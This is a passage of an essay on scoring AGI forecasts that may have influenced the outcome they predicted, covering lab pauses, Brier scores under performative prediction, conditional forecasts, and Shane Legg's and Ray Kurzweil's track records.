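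Anthropic's delay is a better example of a forecast slowing things down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He also wants every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, because AI may soon be able to build its own successor. That prediction is based on current models and doesn't obviously draw on Legg's or Kurzweil's forecasts.

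Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and that the company kept releasing products. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, but this doesn't show that the company gave up much.

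If effective compute grows 15x a year, a six-week stop leaves it lower by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the real loss is smaller. A pause at one company also delays the whole field by less than the length of the pause. If the leader stops for six weeks when its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the field loses only two weeks, and if a company in second place stops, the field may lose nothing. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

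OpenAI's releases also suggest a short delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). By OpenAI's own figures, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Customers got a better model than the one they had in September, a few weeks later than planned.

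Anthropic gave up more time with an earlier model, Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. However, a company can keep using a model for research while withholding it from customers, so delaying a release by four months doesn't delay AGI by four months.

Companies founded on worries about AGI have also sped up its development. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic induces other companies to race too. OpenAI's founders also started out worried about what Google would do with AGI. These companies have paused for weeks so far, which is unlikely to make up for the speedup from the competition they added.

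A law could slow the field much more, because it would bind every American company at once. If developers train three more generations of models before AGI, and each has to wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, the waits would total six to nine months. That is an upper limit, since other work could continue during the waits, but it is about as much time as the forecasts would have saved if they caused a tenth of the growth in spending. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, opposes Amodei's plan and calls it "regulatory capture", since large companies could afford to comply and start-ups couldn't.

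## How should a forecast be scored if it helped cause the outcome?

If belief in the forecasts sped up progress by a few months, that could determine whether AGI arrives before the end of 2028 or 2029, and the forecasters would be partly responsible for a correct date. The usual scoring methods don't account for this because they assume that a forecast has no effect on the event.

### What the Brier score assumes

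The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

If the real probability is q, the expected score for announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

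The term (p − q)² is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability. The term q(1 − q) depends on how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 at even odds and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. A weather forecaster can't change q, so the best she can do is announce q, which makes the penalty zero. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report gets the best expected score.

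Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast leaves the event alone. One early author, McCarthy, spelled the assumption out in 1956. (This was John McCarthy, who had recently given artificial intelligence its name.)

Without that assumption, announcing p changes both terms. A forecaster can then improve her expected score either by getting the probability right or by making the event more predictable.

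### When an honest forecast scores badly

The two response functions from earlier show how much this matters. Writing q(p) for the real probability once people have reacted, the expected score simplifies to

p² + q(p)(1 − 2p)

and for a straight line q = a + bp it becomes

a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p²

Take q = 0.3 + 0.3p first, where p is the announced forecast and q is the probability it produces. The expected score is 0.3 − 0.3p + 0.4p², which is lowest where −0.3 + 0.8p = 0, or p = 0.375. The self-consistent forecast, where p = q, is about 0.43. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore announce 37.5%, even though she knows that the real probability will then be 41.25%. But this only improves her expected score from 0.2449 to 0.2438, and few people would lie for such a small gain.

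With q = 0.1 + 0.8p, the expected score is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p². This curve opens downward instead, so its lowest points are at p = 0 and p = 1.

| Announced probability | Real probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast here, 50%, has the worst expected score. A forecaster could announce that AGI was certain or impossible and expect the same excellent score, because either announcement would largely bring about the outcome it predicted.

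The change happens at a slope of one half, where the p² term disappears. Below that slope, the best report is the self-consistent forecast with its distance from 50% multiplied by

(1 − b) / (1 − 2b)

or 0% or 100% if that would take it out of range. The multiplier is 1.75 at a slope of 0.3. At 0.05, the slope in the earlier funding example, it is about 1.06, so a forecaster whose self-consistent forecast was 30% would do best to announce 29%. For a forecaster with few listeners, the ordinary Brier score works perfectly well. It goes badly wrong only for someone with a great deal of influence, or for a belief that a whole industry shares.

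### Would a different rule help?

The modern mathematics of this problem began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. According to the review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the paper distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one. A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so checking it against those data gives no reason to replace it. An optimal model has the smallest error when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. In the table above, 50% is stable but is also the worst choice.

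The 2020 paper also proved how quickly repeated retraining approaches a stable model. When the forecast is a single probability scored with the Brier score, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by the slope, which is why the steep example took so long to settle.

Perdomo later constructed a more extreme case, in which the real probability is always about one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. Forecasting 50% gives an expected score of 0.25, and forecasting 0% or 100% gives 0.01. He also warns that when a forecaster's influence makes the predictions come true, an onlooker might think the forecaster has no influence and is just very good at predicting.

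Choosing another scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is some response function under which a dishonest report scores better than the only self-consistent one, and this can happen even if the function's slope stays below 1. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best report is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme.

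For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can keep the forecaster's error as small as we like if there is a known limit on how much the outcome's probability changes when the forecast changes. But the stakes then have to vary enormously across the range of probabilities. The same small misreport might cost an expert millions of dollars when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half, and no one would agree to those terms.

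For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2028?" has two possible answers, but a distribution over years, like Legg's, covers dozens. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 usable response functions at random and found the report with the best expected score for each. On average, these reports were a distance of 0.10 from the real probabilities.

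Other researchers have changed the set-up instead. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the standard model and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), several forecasters predict what would follow from each action a decision-maker could take. They compete so that one's gain is another's loss, and under this competition none of them gains by influencing the choice.

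Kapor and Kurzweil's wager is also zero-sum, but Hudson's result doesn't cover it because they bet on the event itself rather than on the consequences of someone else's decision. If a computer passes the test, Kurzweil's foundation collects the money whether he only predicted the event or helped build the computer.

### Forecasts with conditions

Forecasters can also make a forecast conditional on whatever it might influence. Boeken and colleagues give the example of climate scientists, who predict temperatures for several levels of pollution instead of guessing which level governments will allow. The AGI equivalent would be something like "a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if the largest technology companies spend at least $500 billion a year on data centres from 2026".

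They prove that a conditional forecast has one correct answer, whatever the forecaster announces, if the announcement affects the outcome only through the condition and nothing else affects both the condition and the outcome. Neither requirement quite holds for AI. Legg's forecast affected whom DeepMind hired as well as how much money it had. And a research breakthrough can both attract investment and bring AGI closer, so high spending is partly a sign that AI was already progressing well.

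Conditional forecasts also let forecasters cheat. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on Route A, send everyone to Route B, and get a good score for predicting the traffic there. Because everyone avoids Route A, nobody finds out that it would have been fine. Similarly, someone forecasting AI progress could claim that AGI is impossible without enormous spending, and if the spending happened, nobody could check the claim.

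Boeken and colleagues also propose estimating the gap between the forecast and the probability it produced, and scoring the forecaster on that gap. Their method needs at least two outcomes under each condition, so it would suit a hospital or a bank but not a forecast of AGI's first arrival, which can happen only once.

### What Legg's curve says about 2028

Before anyone can score Legg's forecast, they have to decide which one to use. At the end of 2011 he was still giving a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. Counting from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18, so

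- σ² = (2/3) ln(18/15) ≈ 0.122, which makes σ about 0.349;
- μ = ln 18 − σ²/2 ≈ 2.830, which puts the median near the end of 2026.

The end of 2028 is 19 years after the start. The logarithm of 19 is (ln 19 − 2.830)/0.349 ≈ 0.33 standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve, which gives about a 63% chance of AGI by then. The chance by the end of 2029 is 68%.

The curve doesn't exactly reproduce the 90% range of 2018 to 2036 in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Leaving 5% on each side would give a range from mid-2019 to early 2040. But the shortest range containing 90% of the probability runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, with about 2% before it and 8% after it, and Legg may have meant something like that.

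A bigger discrepancy is that Legg's curve gave 63% by the end of 2028, while he gave 50% in an interview in the same year. Both figures assumed no catastrophe. He may have been rounding in the interview or thinking differently that day, but the difference affects his score.

| Forecast | Brier score if it comes true | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's 2011 interview: 50% by 2028 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
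| Legg's curve: 63% by the end of 2028 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Legg in November 2026: 65% by 2028 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Kurzweil: AGI by the end of 2029, read as a certainty | 0 | 1 |

Legg's best-known forecast, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better) whether or not AGI arrives by then, the same as someone who answers 50% to every question. The forecast was very bold in 2011, when most researchers would have given a much lower figure, but the score reflects that only if we compare it with theirs. Someone who said 10% would score 0.81 if AGI came in time and 0.01 if it didn't.

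Kurzweil's score depends on how literally we take his deadline. His even-money bet with Kapor shows only that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of winning.

The curve also shows that Legg's recent odds are a new forecast. Under the old curve, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 given no arrival by the end of 2025 is

(0.63 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 34%

Yet Legg was still saying 50% in December 2025. A year later, the old curve gives about 25%, but he has raised his forecast to 65%. He has good reasons to be more optimistic, because AI improved a lot in the meantime and he now means minimal AGI, which may be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009. But if AGI arrives in 2028, the 65% will deserve credit as a forecast made two years ahead rather than seventeen.

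*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI dates often shift with funding cycles and competitive pressure, which lets promoters avoid accountability. It cites Legg's 2028 forecast among its examples of how widely predictions vary, but that forecast is a poor example of a receding date because it hasn't changed.

### Four ways to score him

We could score a forecast not only on whether the outcome happened, but also on whether the forecast was right given the money people actually spent, whether things happened for the reasons the forecaster gave, and whether smaller predictions came true along the way.

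*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025), which draws on work in epidemic modelling, supports adjusting for the money. It argues that if a model predicts what will happen under a certain scenario, we should judge its calibration under that scenario. A projection of hospital admissions that assumes no vaccine isn't wrong just because a vaccine arrived. A forecast of AGI that assumed modest budgets would deserve the same treatment, but no forecaster wrote down the budgets they assumed.

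Two of Legg's early predictions have passed their deadlines, so they can be scored with all four methods. In 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

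| Method | 10^18 operations per second by 2020 | Proto-AGI by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare outcome | Narrow miss | Miss |
| Outcome given the investment | Can't be scored | Slightly worse miss |
| Stated mechanism | Half right | Mostly right |
| Earlier sub-predictions | Slipping by 2012 | Good |

The supercomputer prediction was close. In November 2020 Japan's Fugaku led the TOP500 ranking with 0.44 × 10^18 operations per second on the benchmark Legg had used. Frontier, an American machine, passed 10^18 in 2022, though Fugaku had already done so in 2020 on a lower-precision test. Reaching Legg's figure from the fastest machine of late 2009 would have required growth of about 1.8x a year, and the actual rate was about 1.65x. That is a good result, given that people had been telling him since 1990 that the growth couldn't last another decade.

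Legg didn't publish a budget with his forecast, so nobody can say whether governments spent more or less than he expected. He based the forecast on a continuing trend and a particular plan. IBM was discussing a machine of this size for 2019, based on the technology in a 20-petaflop computer that he expected in a little over a year. The trend continued a bit more slowly, and a company other than IBM built Frontier. The 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, didn't take the top place until June 2012, which would have given anyone checking the forecast that year a hint that it was running late.

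This prediction is the cleanest test of his foresight because DeepMind did not help build Fugaku or Frontier, and it's hard to imagine that his blog led a government to order a supercomputer. But he reported that reaching this speed by about 2019 was a fairly mainstream expectation, so he deserves credit more for picking the right experts than for seeing something they had missed.

By the end of 2019, the forecast date for proto-AGI, researchers had trained separate systems to recognise images, transcribe speech, play games and write passable text, but no one had combined these abilities in a single system. DeepMind came fairly close in 2022 with Gato, a neural network that could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato didn't process sound, and it was more than two years late.

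One reader of Legg's prediction later guessed that someone who had really tried could have built a suitable system by 2019. That may be true, but it's a weak excuse for Legg, who had co-founded one of the laboratories best placed to try. The miss is also slightly worse because DeepMind got far more computing power than he had reason to expect and still didn't produce the system on time. When he made the prediction, DeepMind was a small start-up short of money, and he couldn't have counted on Google buying it two years later.

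His forecast was more accurate about the mechanism. He correctly said that the abilities would be learnt, at a time when many people in AI still expected to program much of it by hand. The abilities also arrived early enough that someone scoring them separately in 2017 or 2018 would have thought the forecast was on course.

Legg named another milestone in his 2011 interview when asked what would convince him that human-level AI was less than five years away. He said it would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind's Atari program learned from the screen, but it had to learn each game separately. Legg gave no deadline for the milestone, and "getting close" is not a specific time, so it can't be scored as a date. But it does show that he used much the same standard for his company's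 research goals and his forecasting milestones.

### Accuracy, foresight and causal credit

A runner who predicts that she'll finish a marathon in under four hours can make the prediction come true by training harder. We would happily congratulate her, but not for her skill as a forecaster. With AGI it's easy to run these together, so it helps to define three separate things:

- accuracy is how closely the forecast matched the outcome;
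- foresight is how much the forecaster knew about what was going to happen anyway, including how other people would behave;
- causal credit is how far the forecast itself changed the odds.

The two response functions show the difference. Suppose people believed beforehand that AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by some date, which makes the real probability 42% under both functions. A forecaster with no special knowledge then announces 100%.

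| | q = 0.3 + 0.3p | q = 0.1 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|
| Real probability before the announcement | 42% | 42% |
| Real probability after it | 60% | 90% |
| Expected Brier score if the announcement had changed nothing | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Expected Brier score after the announcement | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The forecaster knows equally little in both cases. Her forecast raised the probability of the outcome by 18 points in one case and 48 in the other, and her score improved accordingly. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, that improvement comes from steering. If the outcome responds strongly enough to the forecast, nearly all of a good score can come from steering.

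A lender could measure how its predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes how a bank that predicts an applicant will go bankrupt may refuse a loan, which makes bankruptcy more likely. It proposes testing for such effects by intervening. For example, a bank could ignore its predictions for a few hundred randomly chosen applicants and track what happens to them. The influence of Legg's blog can't be tested this way, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

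It would be hard to isolate one forecaster's share of the effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) contrasts a school that gives extra help to pupils it expects to fail with a navigation app. A pupil's result depends on the prediction about that pupil, but a driver's journey time also depends on what the app told everyone else. AGI forecasts are like the app because an investor's response to Legg's forecast depends on whether she has also heard those of Kurzweil, Musk and Hassabis, so there is no fixed response to Legg's alone. It's more meaningful to ask what the shared expectation did, and to accept that we can't divide the credit precisely among the people who spread it.

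The estimate of years gained is a rough limit here. A shift of a few months would barely affect the accuracy of Legg's wide probability distribution, but it could decide whether Kurzweil's deadline was met.

### Should a forecaster get credit for foreseeing the money?

It is arguably unfair to score Legg and Kurzweil only on what would happen at a given level of spending. AGI was never going to arrive without investment, so anyone who forecast AGI was implicitly forecasting the investment too. Scoring them this way ignores the part that most experts got wrong. Many of those experts knew plenty about algorithms but didn't imagine that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computers.

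This is largely right. Predicting investment by people who had never heard of either man is an ordinary part of forecasting. Even a forecaster who expects to influence events has to judge by how much. That takes skill, and we wouldn't want a scoring rule to penalize it.

However, the forecaster has to have made the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Legg had written in 2011 that there was an 80% chance of very large investment, that AGI by 2028 would be 60% likely with it and 10% likely without it. The overall forecast would be

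0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%

We could then score the 80% and the 60% separately. The investment arrived, so the 80% would score 0.04, and we would score the 60% in 2028. If he had instead expected modest budgets and thought AGI was 50% likely with them, his headline figure would have been the same, but he would deserve no credit for foreseeing the money and would have underestimated how hard the problem was.

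The two men's published forecasts are closer to the second version, since neither predicted budgets on today's scale. The men can take some credit for predicting that people would keep buying more computing power, but not for predicting how much people would spend.

We should also be careful about treating the investment as confirmation of the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) estimates that the big technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year, and describes this spending as an implicit forecast that AI will be transformative. But it adds that a company may spend because it fears falling behind a rival, or because it has a lot of cash and few attractive alternatives. If a company is spending to keep up with rivals, its spending is partly a forecast about them.

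### What can be scored by December 2026

Legg's two early predictions can be scored now, and so can his 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, which gets a squared-error penalty of only 0.01. The forecasts for 2028 and 2029 can't be scored yet.

One way to keep a running score is to ask at the end of each year whether AGI has arrived, and apply the Brier score, where lower is better, to the probability that Legg's curve gave for that date. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, Legg will have accumulated about 0.75 points, while someone who said in 2010 that it would never come will have zero. If AGI arrives in 2028, that person will gain a full point every year from then on, and Legg will take the lead in 2029. A running score therefore favours sceptics until AGI arrives, and doesn't indicate who will have the better score in the end.

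For now the better question is whether the dates look accurate, and they look much more plausible than they did in 2009. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games that come without instructions, the best AI system scored 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Humans can solve every one of the games. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and gave two results for the model:

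- 62.7% with its standard harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its moves;
- 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view.

ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. Both results come from the same day, so the difference isn't progress over time. But the difference makes Legg's forecast harder to score, because he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent, and an agent might reasonably include its harness, much as a person may use a notebook.

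The games are also close to the milestone that Legg described in 2011. To do well, a system has to work out unfamiliar games from what it observes, although their small coloured grids are much easier to perceive than the real world. If Legg still uses that milestone, it's easy to see why he raised his odds.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, which is the right reading of even a near-perfect score. A benchmark of games can show that one gap has closed, but a system passes Legg's own test only if a determined team can find no remaining gaps.

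Marcus also disputed the claim that Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September in *AGI has arrived*. He has a commercial and reputational interest in the argument, as do Huang and Brockman on the other side, but he had published his conditions for AGI years in advance. One was cooking competently in a stranger's kitchen, and a score on a screen-based game is weak evidence of that ability.

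Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived. Marcus's objection is not evidence for or against that prediction, because sceptics would object just as strongly to a premature claim. The prediction can only be scored once AGI has arrived by a standard fixed beforehand.
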